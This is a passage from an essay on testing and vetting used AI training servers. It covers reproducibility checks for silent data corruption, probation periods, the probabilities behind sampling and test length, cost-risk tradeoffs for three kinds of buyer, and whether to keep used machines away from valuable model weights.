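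A buyer should retest any server that fails, because the tests make mistakes. Amazon's system for identifying slow servers wrongly flagged 12.4% of healthy ones and missed 7.8% of bad ones. If 2 of 64 servers were slow, a test with those error rates would flag about eight healthy servers along with the two slow ones, and returning all ten would be expensive and unfair to the seller.

### Comparing a training run with known outputs

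To check for silent data corruption, the buyer trains a small model on a server believed to be healthy, then repeats the identical training on each used server and compares the results. Ma and colleagues describe a cloud provider that runs this test when it installs servers. A buyer without a trusted server could rent one for a day, or run the training on several used servers and use the most common result as the reference.

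The comparison works only if healthy machines produce identical numbers. The buyer has to fix the random seeds and turn on the software's deterministic settings, which keep the order of operations the same. Zheng and colleagues report that this changed the time per step by less than 0.01% at ByteDance. They also found that using a different number of GPUs could change the loss by more than a faulty GPU did, so the test and the reference need the same number of GPUs, connected the same way. Reflection adds that the same seed can produce different random numbers on different generations of GPU, so it creates the starting weights on the CPU.

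When an exact match is impossible, a buyer can use Reflection's method for moving between clusters, which is to compare the loss at every step and check statistically that the differences average zero. This should reveal a large problem, but it would probably have missed most of Ma's faulty nodes, whose loss hardly differed from the healthy node's. Comparing the final weights is much more sensitive.

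Several features of known faults suggest how to design the run:

- One of Ma's nodes made no errors until about step 450, so a run of 100 steps would be too short.
- On two others the error rate peaked in the first few steps, possibly because starting a run loads the whole system heavily. Several separate starts are therefore better than one long run.
- Four of ByteDance's GPUs multiplied matrices correctly in 16-bit formats and failed in others, so the buyer should add tests in 32-bit and 64-bit formats.
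- The model should resemble the buyer's real work. Of the 23 faulty GPUs in Zheng's study, ten came to light when ByteDance ran its own training workloads as offline tests.

Repeating a test helps reveal intermittent faults, but the computing time adds up quickly. The GPU that Lei and colleagues tested gave a different result in one run out of 50. At that rate, a buyer would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

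A single mismatch justifies rejecting the server if the same test always gives the right answer on other servers. The buyer should save the inputs and both results, because the seller may be unable to reproduce the error.

### Probation

A server that has passed its tests can start on less important work. In each 18-server rack in Reflection's clusters, the main job uses the 16 best servers, and the other two run lower-priority work until they are needed as replacements. Reflection's scheduling software also gives every server a health grade, and a job can require a minimum grade. A small buyer could adapt this by giving all its used servers a low grade for the first month and keeping valuable weights and passwords off them.

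During that month, the buyer repeats the training comparison every few days and watches temperature, clock speed, power use and network errors. Amazon found that GPUs drawing 10% to 15% less power than their neighbours often did less work, even when other readings were normal. The buyer should also recheck the firmware for unexpected changes. For a more thorough check, Ma and colleagues propose adding an extra copy of the model to a training job. At each step, this copy repeats the work of a different part of the cluster, and the software compares the two results. This uses more hardware but tests the machines on real work.

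Reflection allows two failures on each health check before it treats a server as repeatedly faulty, and Amazon sends a server for replacement if it needs attention three times in a week. These published rules suit crashes and slowdowns, but one confirmed case of data corruption should be enough to fail a server, because every case that Lei and colleagues confirmed came from a lasting fault.

Testing will not resolve every case. One suspicious GPU at ByteDance set off six warnings in a month, but no offline test could reproduce a fault. A buyer with such a GPU might not persuade the seller to take it back, and could use it only for work whose results are easy to check.

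### How many servers to test, and for how long

Testing only a sample of a shipment saves time but easily misses a few bad machines. As an illustration, suppose 2 of 64 servers are bad and the buyer picks 8 at random. The chance that the sample contains neither bad server is

(56 × 55) / (64 × 63) ≈ 0.76

If two servers in a batch of 64 are bad and the buyer tests eight at random, all eight will be good about 76% of the time, so even a test that never makes a mistake would usually find nothing wrong. The buyer would have to test 50 servers to have a 95% chance of including at least one bad one, and the chance of including both would still be only 61%.

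A single bad server that testing misses can hold up a whole training run. *SIGMA* (2025), which describes training on newly introduced AI chips, reports that many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes because some machines already had hardware problems. The operators now run jobs only on servers that have passed a test. NSA likewise accepts random sampling only until an organisation has automated its testing.

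Sampling works much better for problems that affect much of the shipment. If 32 of the 64 servers had the wrong GPU model, a sample of eight would miss all of them only about 0.2% of the time. A buyer can therefore catch a false description by inspecting a few servers at the seller's warehouse before paying, and then test every machine after delivery.

The length of the test matters just as much. For a second illustration, suppose a fault appears on average once in 100 hours of testing, at a constant rate. The chance that a 48-hour test catches it is

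1 − e^(−48/100) = 1 − e^(−0.48) ≈ 0.38

The test would miss the fault 62% of the time. A 2.5-hour test would catch it 2.5% of the time, and the buyer would need to test for about 300 hours, or 12.5 days, to have a 95% chance of catching it. Short tests are still useful because they find obvious problems, but a pass is weak evidence that a server is free of a fault this rare.

The buyer can extend the test without leaving the server idle by monitoring it during ordinary work. Over 30 days of continuous use, the same fault would have a 99.9% chance of appearing at least once. The buyer would catch it only if the checks covered the calculation that went wrong, so probation should include comparisons of results as well as temperature alarms.

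The two problems also combine. If both bad servers have this fault and the buyer tests eight of the 64 for 48 hours, the chance of finding at least one is about 9%. Testing all 64 for 48 hours raises the chance to 62%.

Real errors often come in bursts, so a constant rate is a simplification. If a GPU made ten errors in quick succession every 1,000 hours, it would still average one per 100 hours, but a 48-hour test would catch it less than 5% of the time. Tyagi and colleagues also simplified by giving each simulated fault a fixed chance of causing an error at every step, and they assumed from earlier reliability reports that most faults are rarely active. If a fault causes errors only in a calculation that the test never performs, running the test for longer won't reveal it.

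A buyer who learns that a server has had many repairs should plan a longer probation. Xiong and colleagues found that the average gap between incidents fell from 719 hours after a server's first incident to 152 hours after its twentieth. When they predicted the time until a server's next incident of any kind, a model that used the server's age and past incidents scored 93% for accuracy, compared with 75% for a model that assumed a constant rate.

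### Three buyers

The full procedure is worth more to some buyers than to others. A rough way to compare them is to set the money that a used server saves against the harm it might do. Buying used makes financial sense if

S − C > p × L

Here S is the saving compared with new servers, C is the extra cost of the checks, L is the loss from a serious compromise or failure, and p is how much buying used adds to the probability of that loss, after the checks. Dividing S − C by L gives the highest added risk at which the purchase still pays. The amounts in this table are invented:

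| Buyer | Saving | Cost of checks | Possible loss | Highest acceptable added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | $60,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | 50% |
| Small cloud | $1 million | $200,000 | $8 million | 10% |
| Lab with valuable weights | $2 million | $400,000 | $800 million | 0.2% |

The university group buys two or three servers and mostly trains models that it will publish anyway. An intruder could still use the servers to attack the rest of the university, so isolation, new passwords and ordinary firmware updates are worthwhile. The group can probably skip rewriting chips by hand. Its main worry is publishing a wrong result, which it can make less likely by repeating important experiments on another machine.

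Simple checks before each job also help. The software that ran OLMo 2's training multiplied two arrays of numbers on the assigned GPUs before each job and took a server out of use if this failed. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025) proposes tests that researchers run themselves as part of a job to find problems such as an overheated GPU or one with too little free memory. These checks take very little work but are unlikely to catch rare corruption.

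**The small cloud** rents whole servers to customers, who may have full control of them. It needs to run all eight steps on every machine it buys. After each customer leaves, it also has to check the firmware, restore it and replace the passwords, or it will recreate the problem that Eclypsium found at IBM. Probation is harder for a cloud because its customers expect working machines. It could use newly bought machines for its own jobs first, or rent them at a discount to customers who know the machines are on probation.

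Running every hardware test between customers would take too long. Xiong and colleagues simulated a month of jobs on a cluster and compared three policies. Without testing, each server averaged 12 hours of use between incidents. Running all the tests before every job raised the average to 236 hours but took 100 hours of testing per server. Choosing tests based on each server's history raised it to 262 hours and took only 8 hours of testing. The researchers assumed that the full set of tests finds every problem, so real results would be worse. Still, the simulation supports running the full set at purchase and shorter tests later.

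Testing uses little GPU time compared with what interruptions waste. Reflection's main training run had 103 recoveries in about 22 days, and a typical restart lost roughly an hour. If a restart lost the same hour on a 240-GPU cluster, it would waste 240 GPU-hours. A two-hour test of one eight-GPU server uses 16 GPU-hours, so preventing a single interruption would save as much GPU time as testing 15 servers uses.

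The lab has the most difficult decision because its possible loss is so large and nobody has measured how often used AI servers contain malicious firmware, before or after checks like these. With the invented figures, the lab would have to be confident that buying used adds less than 0.2 percentage points to the risk of losing its weights. Even if the added risk were that low, it would be very hard to show this by testing servers.

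### Whether to use them near valuable weights

Even a lab has a case for buying used servers, because new ones need most of the same tests. A lab that already tests thoroughly would spend relatively little extra on testing used ones. If it buys them directly from an operator that kept good records, it may know more about them than about a new server from an unfamiliar supplier. The savings could also pay for spare machines or better monitoring.

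The main argument for keeping used servers out of a sensitive cluster is the risk of deliberate attack. Longer testing steadily reduces the risk from hardware faults, but an attacker who expects a test can write malware that does nothing until it finds valuable weights. The probation period would then only delay the theft, and one compromised server may be enough to carry it out. The buyer can rewrite the BMC and UEFI firmware but has to trust manufacturers' updates for most other parts.

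I think the second argument is stronger for clusters that hold weights worth hundreds of millions of dollars, because buying used saves little compared with what the buyer could lose, and testing cannot show for certain that a server is safe.

The lab can still use the machines for work that rarely requires secret weights, such as preparing data, running published models and testing software. Putting them in a separate cluster with its own management network and passwords would limit what a compromised server could reach. When GPUs are short, engineers will be tempted to move a used server that has shown no problems into the main cluster. A lab that chooses this arrangement should therefore enforce the separation in its scheduling software and network, so that moving a server requires a decision by someone responsible for security.
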